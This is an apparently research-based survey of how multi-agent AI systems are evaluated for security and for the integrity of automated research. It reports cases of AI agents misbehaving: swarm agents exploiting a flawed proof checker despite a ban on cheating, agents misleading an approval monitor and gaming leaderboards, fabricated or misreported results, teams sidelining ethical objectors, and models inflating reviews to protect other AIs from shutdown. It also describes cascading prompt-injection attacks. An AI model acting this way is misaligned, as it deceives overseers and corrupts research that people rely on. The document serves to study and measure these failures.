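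The average success rates also cover only a selected set of attacks, not everything an attacker might try. An and colleagues used an automated process that kept the attacks a language model rated as most harmful and hardest to notice. Kavathekar and colleagues tested an agent that relied only on persuasion, but it failed every time and isn't among their six main attacks. Both benchmarks mostly use models from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

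### Privacy failures inside the group

A benchmark that checks only the final output can miss private information leaked between agents. *AgentLeak* found private information in the final output of 27.2% of multi-agent runs, compared with 43.2% for single agents. But when the researchers also counted messages between agents and shared memory, total exposure in the multi-agent systems rose to 68.9%.

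The larger figure, 68.9%, includes cases where private information appeared in an internal message and may not have reached an outsider. How serious such a leak is depends on who can read the message. For example, a hospital's booking agent may need to know that a patient has an appointment, but not the diagnosis. If another of the hospital's agents sends it the diagnosis, that is still a failure of data protection, but usually a less serious one than publishing the diagnosis.

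*MAGPIE* has no attacker. Its agents negotiate over matters such as resources and university admissions, and their private information is essential to the task. Each negotiation has a solution if the agents know each other's secrets, so an agent could do well at the task by revealing everything. The benchmark therefore measures success and privacy separately. An earlier version, *MAGPIE* (2025), had 158 tasks, which explains why papers give different sizes for the benchmark.

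### Measuring how an attack spreads

None of these tests directly measures how many agents an attack reaches. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do so. It defines "agent cascading injection" as an attack in which hostile instructions enter through one agent and pass to others that trust it, and the attack's "blast radius" as the total number of compromised agents.

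Suppose that an agent trusts *k* compromised agents, and that each has a probability *p* of compromising it. In the simplest version of their model, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 0.3, one compromised agent has a 30% chance of success, and three have a combined chance of 66% if their attempts are independent. But if all three forward the same message, an agent that rejects it once may well reject it every time, and the real probability could stay close to 30%. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how attacks can spread than for predicting how far they will spread.

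Sharma and colleagues proposed recording the share of agents compromised, the number of steps the attack travelled, the time until detection and the severity of the harm. Their four test scenarios include a team that drafts a research proposal from corrupted data and a medical team that repeats a false diagnosis. They also suggested combining the measurements into a score out of 100 but didn't set the weights, so two systems could swap places in a ranking depending on whether slow detection or severe harm counts for more.

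They left the construction of the benchmark to later work, and researchers have since built only parts of it. An and colleagues adopted the term for the attack, but they used different scenarios and scores. Their nearest equivalent to a measure of spread is the Propagation Vulnerability Index:

PVI = Σ (Lᵢ / ΣLⱼ) · ASRᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the shortest distance from malicious agent *i* to the final response, and ASRᵢ is the attack success rate when that agent is malicious. The index gives more weight to attacks that start further from the final response. It doesn't count the agents compromised along the way, so an attack that takes over five agents can score the same as one that takes over two.

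Yang and colleagues point to work by other researchers that measures separate parts of the problem, namely how harm grows as it passes between agents and how connections affect leaks.

### Why attack success rates cannot be compared

The attack success rate (ASR) is the most common security metric in Yang and colleagues' audit. Thirteen of the evaluations calculate one, but they count different events. Suppose a researcher runs the same attack ten times on a group of four agents. The attack compromises one agent in four of the runs and two agents in another two runs. Only one run ends in real harm, such as an unauthorised payment. An evaluation could count eight compromised agents, six runs with a compromised agent, or one harmful run.

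| What the benchmark counts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised agents | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| Runs with at least one compromised agent | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Runs with verified harm | 1 of 10 | 10% |

All three figures are correct. If the same attack enters a different system in three of ten runs, but compromises all four agents and causes harm each time, the ASR is 30% by every measure. The original system looks worse if the benchmark counts runs with a compromised agent (60%), but better if it counts compromised agents or verified harm, so a reader who sees only the label "ASR" can't tell which system is safer.

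The definition of success can matter just as much within a single benchmark. When GPT-4o agents took fixed turns in TAMAS, collusion succeeded in 3 of 50 cases (6%) if both colluding agents had to use the malicious tools, and in 24 (48%) if one was enough. The stricter rule is a better measure of collusion, but the looser one may be a better guide to harm if a single agent can cause the damage.

Ordinary failures can also look like successful attacks. When an agent deliberately gives false or useless answers, Kavathekar and colleagues count the attack as successful if the team fails its task. But even with no attacker present, teams of GPT-4 agents taking turns in a fixed order called only 31% of the tools they needed on harmless tasks. Some of the failures counted as successful attacks might therefore have happened without the attack.

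A result from ACIArena illustrates the same difficulty. CAMEL solved about 7% of the medical tasks without an attack and about 14% under attacks meant to disrupt it. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the attacks reduced performance, even though their success rate was 31%.

How researchers decide whether an attack succeeded adds further uncertainty. Kavathekar and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge some of the attacks and compared its decisions with human labels on 140 logs. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 90% for collusion but 75% for attacks in which agents deliberately contradicted each other.

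Yang and colleagues recommend stating the unit in the name, as in "per-agent ASR" or "per-run ASR", and defining what counts as success. They also recommend measuring each stage of an attack when making claims about how it spreads. In the ten-run example, an ASR of 10% would not show that the attack entered six runs and stopped before causing harm in five of them. A defender needs to know this because keeping the attack out and limiting its effects require different changes.

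### What fixed membership leaves out

Nearly all of the 44 evaluations fix the group's membership in advance. Twenty of them test admission, but this category includes documents and messages as well as new agents. Most of the 20 therefore test how the group handles incoming documents and messages rather than new agents.

Admission rules can decide whether a security guarantee holds. In classical research on fault-tolerant computing, a group of *n* members can reach reliable agreement with *f* faulty or malicious members if

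f < n/3.

A group of seven can tolerate two malicious members, because the guarantee holds when fewer than a third are malicious. But if one of the two creates another agent that also gets a vote, three of the eight members are malicious. That is more than a third, so the guarantee no longer applies, even though the attacker hasn't compromised any honest agents. A benchmark that fixes the number of malicious agents in advance can't reveal this weakness.

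Trust can also change during a group's work. An agent might do small jobs honestly until others rely on it, then misuse its position. A test that fixes trust at the start can't measure whether the other agents trust an attacker too quickly or withdraw that trust too slowly.

Revoking an agent's access does not undo what the agent has already done. If the company removes the research agent from the lunch team, the expensive menu remains in the shared plan, and any agents that the research agent created may still have the permissions it gave them. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish between containing an attack and recovering from it. Recovery requires finding everything the attack changed, repairing it and checking that the repair worked. They found less direct testing of recovery than of prevention or containment.

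When agents have different owners, perhaps no single owner can do all this. The company can search its own records but not the caterer's. Shekkizhar and colleagues' tests came closer to this situation by giving each agent its own principal and private files. However, the researchers ran every container and could compare all the logs, which separate companies usually can't do.

### Threats without an outside attacker

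OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guides, has one on threats to multi-agent systems. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt propose 17 additions. They judge that the guide omits ten of these threats and covers the other seven only partly. Many of the 17 can arise without an outside attacker.

| Proposed threat | Example | Source of the problem |
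|---|---|---|
| Combined use of different models | An attacker divides a harmful task between models that each seem safe | An outside attacker |
| Pressure through delegation | A planner forces a task through despite a checker's objections | A more powerful agent |
| Emergent insider threat | Agents attack a checker because their objectives conflict with its job | The agents' own incentives |
| Goal drift | An instruction changes slightly each time one agent passes it to another | Ordinary miscommunication |
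| Distortion by monitoring | A security filter removes a detail, so an agent retrieves the wrong data | The defence itself |

Distortion by monitoring is an especially useful addition because security benchmarks usually treat monitoring as part of the solution. In a related result, An and colleagues found that one defence cut the success rate of attempts to take over MetaGPT on coding tasks from 79% to 12%, but also cut MetaGPT's own success rate on those tasks from 58% to 7% when there was no attack.

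The longer list makes it harder to separate security from reliability. If a message loses detail as it passes between agents, the only result may be a bad answer. Yang and colleagues count a change in behaviour as a security failure only if it violates a stated property or boundary. Under this rule, goal drift counts if it leads an agent to spend more than its authorised budget, but not if it only makes the agent's output less useful.

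Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give examples of these threats but do not measure how often they occur. The tests they suggest include deliberately corrupting messages, having one agent propose an unsafe action to see whether another objects, and running long simulations in which researchers look for unexpected behaviour. The long simulations are the most likely to reveal failures that nobody has listed, but they are hard to turn into a benchmark because a scoring rule has to specify in advance what to count.

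### The case for closed tests

Fixed membership also lets researchers repeat an attack under the same conditions, change one part of the system and see whether the result changes. An and colleagues did this with the CORBA blocking attack. They found that, with the same pattern of connections, changing the agents' roles could make an attack that almost always succeeded largely ineffective. Earlier studies had concentrated on the connections. The effect of roles would have been much harder to identify if agents had also been joining, leaving and changing their permissions during the test.

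Closed tests are therefore well suited to checking whether a specific weakness exists or a defence blocks a known attack. Designers need to fix any weakness that lets an attack succeed in a small group with known members before they let strangers in, though a failed attack is evidence only about the membership and permissions tested. Researchers could extend such a test gradually, for example by letting one new agent join halfway through with everything else unchanged. A later version could remove that agent and check which of its messages, permissions and copies remain.

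## What do tests of agent research teams cover?

In security tests, the damage usually appears during the run. When agents do research on AI, the damage could appear much later, in a new model that people trained or approved because of the agents' results. Agent research teams are also supposed to check their own work, but the agents checking for mistakes may run on the same model as the agents that made them.

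### How errors could reach later models

Developers already use models to develop other models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that frontier models now help develop their successors. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

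*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5's data could have taught the stronger model a fault that the audit didn't measure.

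In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider what could happen if developers repeated this process many times. Agents would research how to align the next generation of models and help estimate whether those models were safe. If the estimate was favourable, developers would deploy the new models, which would then help assess their successors.

An agent with a hidden objective could sabotage this plan, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even with honest agents, because much of the work has no clear test of success and human judgement of it is unreliable. Training agents to produce work that people approve of removes only the errors that people notice. Agents can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. In most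 sciences, later experiments correct such errors, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Human researchers share assumptions and make mistakes too, so the argument depends on agents' errors being harder to find than human errors. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect this but do not measure it. One reason is that agents with the same weights and training data may all make the same mistake.

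An invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose that *n* agents check an experiment for a flaw. With probability *c*, the flaw falls in a blind spot that they all share, and otherwise each agent misses it independently with probability *m*. The probability that all of them miss it is

c + (1 − c)mⁿ.

If c is 5% and m is 5.3%, a single agent misses the flaw about 10% of the time, and five agents all miss it about 5% of the time. If the five had no shared blind spot and each missed 10% of flaws independently, they would all miss it once in 100,000 times. Adding copies of the same reviewer cannot reduce the chance that all of them miss the flaw below c.

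### A proposed test of false reporting

The 2025 survey, written by a student, argued that public tests would be inadequate if developers automated large parts of AI research, because the tests have gaps in realism and in their coverage of failure modes and threat models.

The survey proposed a test with two agents, a research engineer and a supervisor. Their official job is to find out whether a method makes a language model produce unsafe code less often. Each also has a secret instruction to report the opposite of what the experiment shows, so they should make a useless method look promising. The agents succeed if they convince a neutral judge, who can be a person or a language model.

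This would test collusion in a setting where it could do serious harm, but the result would depend heavily on what the judge could see. Two agents might easily fool a judge who reads only their report but fail to fool one who reruns their code. The judge should also assess honest teams, since a judge that rejected every report would otherwise appear to be a perfect detector. Even then, the test would measure only the agents' ability to collude and would not cover honest errors.

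### A hundred agents and a weak checker

Google DeepMind came closer to testing a large research team, though by accident. Its researchers wanted to see how agents collaborate, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, but their work led to *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026).

In a test that Clark describes in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro were given 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple ones to unsolved conjectures. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which automatically received every accepted proof. They were forbidden to cheat and told that any attempt would earn no credit. The first agent to submit an accepted proof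 claimed the problem permanently.

In *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), the program that accepted proofs did not fully check whether a proof established the intended statement. After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then discovered that the program would accept a file that replaced a hard problem with a trivial one. The library published the false proof just as it published real ones. Other agents studied it, copied the technique into their notes and shared it in private messages. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. A benchmark that counted accepted proofs would have scored the group at 100%, when the true figure was 52%.

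DeepMind's researchers sorted the 100 agents into four groups, and Clark lists the percentage in each.

| Group | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the false proofs |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used them |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and warned others or complained |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the flaw |

The overall cheating rate of 14% understates how readily the agents cheated, because it includes the 62 that didn't notice the flaw. Of the 38 that did, 14 cheated (37%) and 24 objected (63%), though Clark reports that some of those that cheated also proposed fixes for the checker.

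The competition gave agents a reason to cheat. Some agents claimed problems with false proofs while honest agents were still working on difficult proofs of the same problems. One agent wrote that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", because it had seen other agents cheat without penalty.

The objectors had no effective way to stop this. Agents couldn't remove a false proof or penalise another agent, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over. Prover-beta inspected the library after losing a hard problem, warned three other agents and stopped work in protest. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw, posted a public warning and left. Others asked the organisers to reopen the problems, and some proposed a stricter checker that would compare the final theorem with the intended one.

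### What the run can show

The run shows that a false result can spread through a group of research agents even when the agents are told not to cheat and many of them object. Because the agents left written records, the researchers could trace the false proofs from the library into other agents' notes.

The percentages are much less certain than a sample of 100 agents would suggest, because the agents influenced each other. If ρ is the correlation between the behaviour of any two agents in a run, *n* agents provide roughly as much information as

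n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 agents are worth about nine. The correlation in this run is unknown, but it may well have been higher, since so many agents learned of the flaw from the same library. If prover-theta had found it half an hour later, more agents might have noticed it, or the honest agents might have solved more of the problems first.

The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but this doesn't show how often it would occur in other research teams, which may have a better checker or no race for credit. Measuring the effect of the race would require repeating the experiment without it.

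Agents may behave better when they think they are being tested, which could explain some of the honesty these agents showed. Prover-phi, one of the objectors, wrote that the organisers had planted the open problems to test alignment. Prover-phi was mistaken if The Next Web's account of the researchers' aims is right.

DeepMind's researchers argue that fixing the checker wouldn't be enough, because agents would keep finding new flaws. They would rather give agents ways to dispute results and impose sanctions. In formal mathematics, the stricter checker that some agents proposed would probably have stopped this particular method. Their argument is more convincing for ordinary AI research, where no program can reliably determine whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

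### When the original researchers grade the work

Kirgis and colleagues took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors, and could delegate work to subagents. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

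The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents completed all the engineering but abandoned their most promising ideas after small, unconvincing experiments. When reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

The logs, unlike the grades, show how the agents treated each other's work. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents, caught all five, so none reached the final papers. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a detection rate of 100%, because the count would omit any false result that both the coordinator and the people reading the logs missed.

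The experiment also shows why agents' ability to review research is hard to measure. A subagent that saw only the finished paper reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers were poor, so the results can't show whether the subagent recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

Testing whether agents can judge research requires both good and bad papers. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) lists two relevant benchmarks. SoundnessBench tests whether an agent can distinguish sound from unsound research, and SPOT tests whether it can find serious errors in real papers. Neither appears to test whether agents can find errors in their own team's work, where a blind spot the agents share would matter most.

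The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that agents had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which could have affected their choices. Even so, the newer results in *Into the Unknown*, discussed below, suggest that agents still struggle with open research problems.

### When benchmarks grade the work

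Chen and colleagues' main experiments used teams of agents and automatic scoring. For each of ten alignment failures, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train the failure out of a small model. They shared a leaderboard and a forum where they could read each other's results and code.

A separate program tested each trained model on several benchmarks. For each one, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the model had achieved:

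(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the score before training and 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. Unlike an ordinary average, this falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark, so agents couldn't do well by concentrating on the easiest.

The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, which is good evidence that the methods worked, at least on the behaviour those benchmarks measure. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), drops the word "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

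They also checked the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. In ten, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that had to approve its plan. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

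The agents had less reason to cheat than DeepMind's agents did, because claiming a result did not stop other agents from working on the same problem. The 2.4% may also be too low. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on each suspected case, so any cheating it failed to recognise in other copies of itself would be missing from the count.

The teams often settled on the same approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. The agents switched when something else worked better, so this isn't necessarily a failure. But if the usual approach had a hidden flaw, nearly all of a team's results would share it.

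To check for side effects, the scoring program rejected a model if the margin of error for any of three ability scores lay wholly below the original model's. The score for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every fall was within the margin of error, so every model passed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can only rule out a collapse.

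If training had no effect on this score, ten falls in a row would be about as likely as ten coin flips all landing heads, or 1 in 1,024. Some runs started from the same model, so the true odds are less extreme, but the pattern is still much stronger evidence than any single run. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake, where each result looks acceptable and the problem becomes clear only when someone considers the results together.

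### Papers that misreport their evidence

Several 2026 benchmarks test for false reporting directly. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave research problems from 15 papers to nine agents, and none of the 135 submissions was valid. The reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85 submissions (63%), and 68 (50%) claimed work the agent hadn't completed. Among the recent models, GPT-6 Astra completed eight of its 15 submissions by a lenient standard and Claude Opus 5.5 completed four, but none of these met the scientists' requirements.

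*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents invent or misrepresent results when under pressure to finish. In earlier studies, some agents made up placeholder data when an experiment crashed and reported the analysis as though it had worked. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which reviews this research, cites an older benchmark in which about 80% of the inspected cases had fabricated or invalid results.

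These rates seem to contradict Kirgis and colleagues, who found no significant attempt to cheat. In their runs, the agents usually gave up attractive claims and reported negative results. Part of the difference is that Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or misrepresented evidence to make a paper more convincing, whereas *Into the Unknown* counts any number that contradicts the evidence, including an honest mistake. Kirgis and colleagues also had a coordinator that checked the subagents' work, and they studied far fewer papers.

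The benchmarks treat each research system as a single author. They can show that a false number reached the final paper, but not whether another agent noticed it, ignored it or based further experiments on it. That information would help a developer decide whether to improve the agent that runs the experiments or the one that reviews them.

### Teams that ignore their objectors

Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave his virtual laboratory a critic agent that looks for mistakes in the other agents' work, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*. His research found that groups of agents tend to compromise even when they know which member is the expert, so a critic's correct objections may have little effect.

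Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found something similar in business and software teams. They compared teams with single agents running on the same model, using 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution was often unethical. Ten were consultancy projects based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. In the other two, agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

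Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better for the client than single agents but scored lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, a language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 against the published principles used to train Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, partly because they refused more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Without refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human graders, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical.

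The messages suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and the agents that received them often lost sight of the ethical problem. When an agent did raise concerns, the other agents ignored its emails and then stopped including it. In the software teams, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the newer model made every system more ethical or reduced the gap between teams and single agents, so they fitted the equation

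score = β₁ · team + β₂ · newer + β₃ · (team × newer),

with an adjustment for the different consultancy tasks. "Team" and "newer" are 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The gap is therefore β₁ for the older model and β₁ + β₃ for the newer one. These scores run from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Ethics gap with Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
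| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings but stayed the same in the third. It was mostly absent in the two GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested. One of them, GPT-4.1, scored low on ethics even as a single agent, which left less room for a gap. The results show that testing a model alone can give wrong results for a team, and that the size of the error depends on the model and the task. They don't show that teams are generally less ethical.

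None of the 12 tasks was a research project, so Shen and colleagues didn't test whether a research team would also stop consulting an agent that doubted a result. This is plausible, especially because DeepMind's objectors had so little influence.

Reviewers may also be too lenient with other agents. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study of seven models by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. The findings suggest that an agent may inflate its review of another agent's work if it thinks a poor review could get that agent shut down. In a research team, this would make agreement between agents weaker evidence that a result is correct.

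### Research failures and the tests that exist

Most of these studies test either the quality of the research or the behaviour of the group. Few measure how the group's behaviour affects whether its findings are true. Where an entry in the table below is marked "none found", a test may still exist, since developers may not publish all of theirs.

| Failure | Nearest tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
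| An agent invents or misreports results | *Into the Unknown*; *SciIntegrity-Bench* | Whether other agents catch the false result or build on it |
| Reviewers miss an honest error | SPOT; SoundnessBench | Review of the team's own work |
| Agents share a blind spot | None found, though Chen and colleagues record how often agents choose the same method | Planted errors, with reviewers on the same model and on different ones |
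| Cheating spreads through the team | DeepMind's swarm study | Planned comparisons of different checkers and incentives |
| The team ignores a valid objection | DeepMind's swarm study; Shen and colleagues, for business and software | Experiments in AI research where the objector is right |
| Agents give other agents inflated reviews | The study described by Fortune | Reviews of research results |
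| A team deliberately misreports a safety experiment | None found; the 2025 survey proposes one | Whether agents would do this without instructions |
| An error passes into a later model | None found | A planted error that researchers follow from the experiment to the trained model |

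## When does a failure depend on interaction between agents?

When a team of agents reports a false result, one agent working alone might have made the same mistake. To find out whether interaction mattered, researchers have to compare the team with a baseline, and the right baseline depends on how the interaction could have contributed.

### Four roles for interaction

Yang and colleagues distinguish four cases, shown here with invented examples.

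| Role of interaction | Example | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Inherited*: the failure is about as likely without interaction | An agent misreads a price list and would also misread it alone | The same task with a single agent |
| *Amplified*: interaction makes a possible failure more likely, widespread, lasting or harmful | The wrong price enters a shared plan and five agents use it | The same task with a single agent, or with the connection removed |
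| *Created by combination*: the failure appears only when agents or steps come together | Three agents each release one permitted detail about a patient, and together the details identify her | Each part alone, then all the parts together |
| *Definable only for a group*: the failure concerns a relation between agents | Two sellers' agents agree on a price | Groups in which that relation varies |

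The same attack can belong in different rows of the table depending on the system. A malicious instruction on a web page may mislead only the agent that opened the page, or it may enter a shared memory and mislead agents that never opened it.

Collusion belongs in the last row because it requires more than one agent. Removing the other agents would remove the collusion, so the researcher has to keep the group and change how its members interact, for example by closing a private channel.

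Yang and colleagues cite a study that split a harmful prompt into fragments as an example of a failure created by combination. The researchers tested single fragments and the full combination, so they could show that the harm came from combining them.

Such comparisons are uncommon in the 44 security evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited. Twenty-one study an inherited or amplified effect, but only six of these compare the group with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but not whether it would work equally well on one agent. Thirty-six evaluations study something with no meaningful single-agent counterpart, and only 12 of these vary the relation between agents. For example, MESA removes communication links between agents, and CalBench changes the rules by which they coordinate. The two counts add up to 57, so at least 13 evaluations appear in both.

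Thirty-nine of the 44 evaluations compare at least two conditions. However, these may be two attacks or two defences, and comparing those gives little information about the effect of interaction.

Detailed traces can't replace the missing comparison. A trace may show that one agent received a false message, another saved it and a third made a payment, but the third agent might have made the payment anyway. Yang and colleagues found that only one of the 20 evaluations that observe full traces reports an explicit graph of which events depended on which. They recommend replaying the run or removing a step to test a chain of events, even when it looks clear.

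### Measuring the effect

For a failure that can occur both with and without interaction, the size of the effect is

Δ = F(connected) − F(separate),

where F is the failure rate. This is a matched comparison if the agents, tasks and budget are the same in both conditions and only the connection differs.

Suppose that four agents check invoices, and a run fails if they approve at least one false invoice. With a shared message board, they fail in 36 of 200 runs (18%). Without it, they fail in 20 of 200 (10%). The interaction effect is

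18% − 10% = 8 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 15 points, so interaction probably does some harm. With only 50 runs in each condition and the same failure rates, the interval would run from −5.5 to 21.5 points, and the researcher couldn't tell whether the message board helped or hurt.

| Separate agents | Connected agents | Effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
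| 10% | 10% | 0 | Inherited |
| 10% | 18% | +8 points | Amplified |
| 0% | 8% | +8 points | Created by combination |
| 10% | 4% | −6 points | Reduced by interaction |
| No meaningful rate | 8% | Undefined | Definable only for a group |

Researchers should report the failure rates both with and without interaction, because an 8-point increase can mean that interaction made an existing problem worse or created a new one.

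The definition of failure also has to stay the same when comparing single-agent and multi-agent systems. *AgentLeak*'s total leak rate of 68.9% for multi-agent systems includes leaks in messages between agents. A single agent sends no such messages, so a fair comparison uses only the final output, where the leak rate was 16 percentage points lower for multi-agent systems than for single agents.

Budgets matter because groups usually take more actions than single agents, which gives them more chances to fail. If every action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 100 actions causes harm in about 10% of runs. A team that takes 400 actions causes harm in about 33% of runs, even if the agents have no influence on each other.

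Extra computation can also make teams look better than they are. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), a system that combined answers from several models scored 7.1 points higher than a single answer on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. But repeated sampling from one model, with a comparable amount of computation, gained 4.4 points, so only the remaining 2.7 points could be due to the multi-agent design.

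Other studies find that teams have no advantage once the budgets match. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested three families of models on questions that require several linked facts, and single agents did as well as teams or better. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team scored 1.5 points higher than a single agent with the same number of model calls, well within the range of chance. *PACE* (2026) cites a study of 260 configurations in which teams helped less as the underlying model became more competent, and eventually did worse than a single agent. Because all these results concern accuracy, they don't predict the outcome of a safety comparison, but they show why one needs equal budgets.

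Comparing a team with one agent also changes more than the connection between agents. Shen and colleagues tried to compare business teams and single agents fairly by asking the single consultant to simulate a discussion between the same roles and allowing the single programmer more iterations. But the teams still differed in how they divided the work as well as in their messages, so the ethics gap is evidence about the whole organisation.

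A difference between teams and single agents can come from the tools the agents use to communicate. Teams running on GPT-5-mini got much worse results for the client than single agents did, partly because they struggled to send emails in the required format. Removing the email system would have improved their results but would not have shown how the agents influenced each other.

### A search for software vulnerabilities

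Anthropic's vulnerability search shows how much an unmatched comparison can exaggerate the benefit of coordination. Anthropic gave 45 agents their own virtual machines, a shared forum and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. The independent agents in the comparison each searched an assigned part of the code.

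| Mythos Preview | Coordinated group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Findings per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Findings per million tokens, core code only | about 5 | 3.2 |

The group found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents, but it used four times as many tokens. Per token, it found three times as many. Roughly half of its findings were outside the core directories that the independent agents had to search. Counting only the core code reduces the per-token advantage to a factor of about 1.5, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable.

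Coordination may still have helped. If the independent agents found vulnerabilities at random intervals, their 21 findings are compatible with a true rate of 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens. The group also used some of its tokens outside the core code, which makes its rate inside the core look lower than it was.

There was no comparison with agents that could search anywhere but couldn't use the forum, so the results don't separate the effect of coordinating from the effect of choosing where to look. Agents in the group specialised and built their own tools, but agents without a forum might also have moved towards code where they expected to find more flaws.

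The totals also don't show the overlap between the methods, which was only 12 vulnerabilities. The much larger group search missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. A defender could do better by using both methods than by choosing the one with the higher rate.

Anthropic chose a task that agents could easily divide. An agent that misses a vulnerability doesn't damage another agent's search. The result therefore gives little reason to expect equally small interaction effects in tasks where each agent builds on the others' work.

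### When copies fail together

Agents can fail together without influencing each other at all. Suppose that a company runs 50 agents and each fails on 2% of its tasks. The average number of failures per run is

50 × 0.02 = 1.

This average is the same whether the agents fail independently or are identical copies that always fail on the same tasks, but the distribution of failures is very different.

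| | Independent failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per run | 1 | 1 |
| Runs with no failures | 36% | 98% |
| Runs with five or more failures | 0.3% | 2% |
| Runs in which all 50 fail | practically never | 2% |

Which pattern is worse depends on how failures cause harm. If 50 agents check a transaction for fraud and one objection is enough to block it, independent agents would almost never all miss the fraud, whereas identical agents would miss it 2% of the time. But if a single mistaken agent can delete a database, independent agents would delete it in 64% of runs and identical ones in 2%.

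*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measures how strongly two agents' failures are associated when one hands its work to the other. In an evaluation covering 18,000 assignments, two copies of a small Mistral model both failed on 90% of the assignments on which either failed. The association weakened when the researchers replaced the second agent with a different model and kept the handoff, so sharing a model must explain at least part of it. Because the agents worked in sequence, the first agent's errors could also have caused some of the second's.

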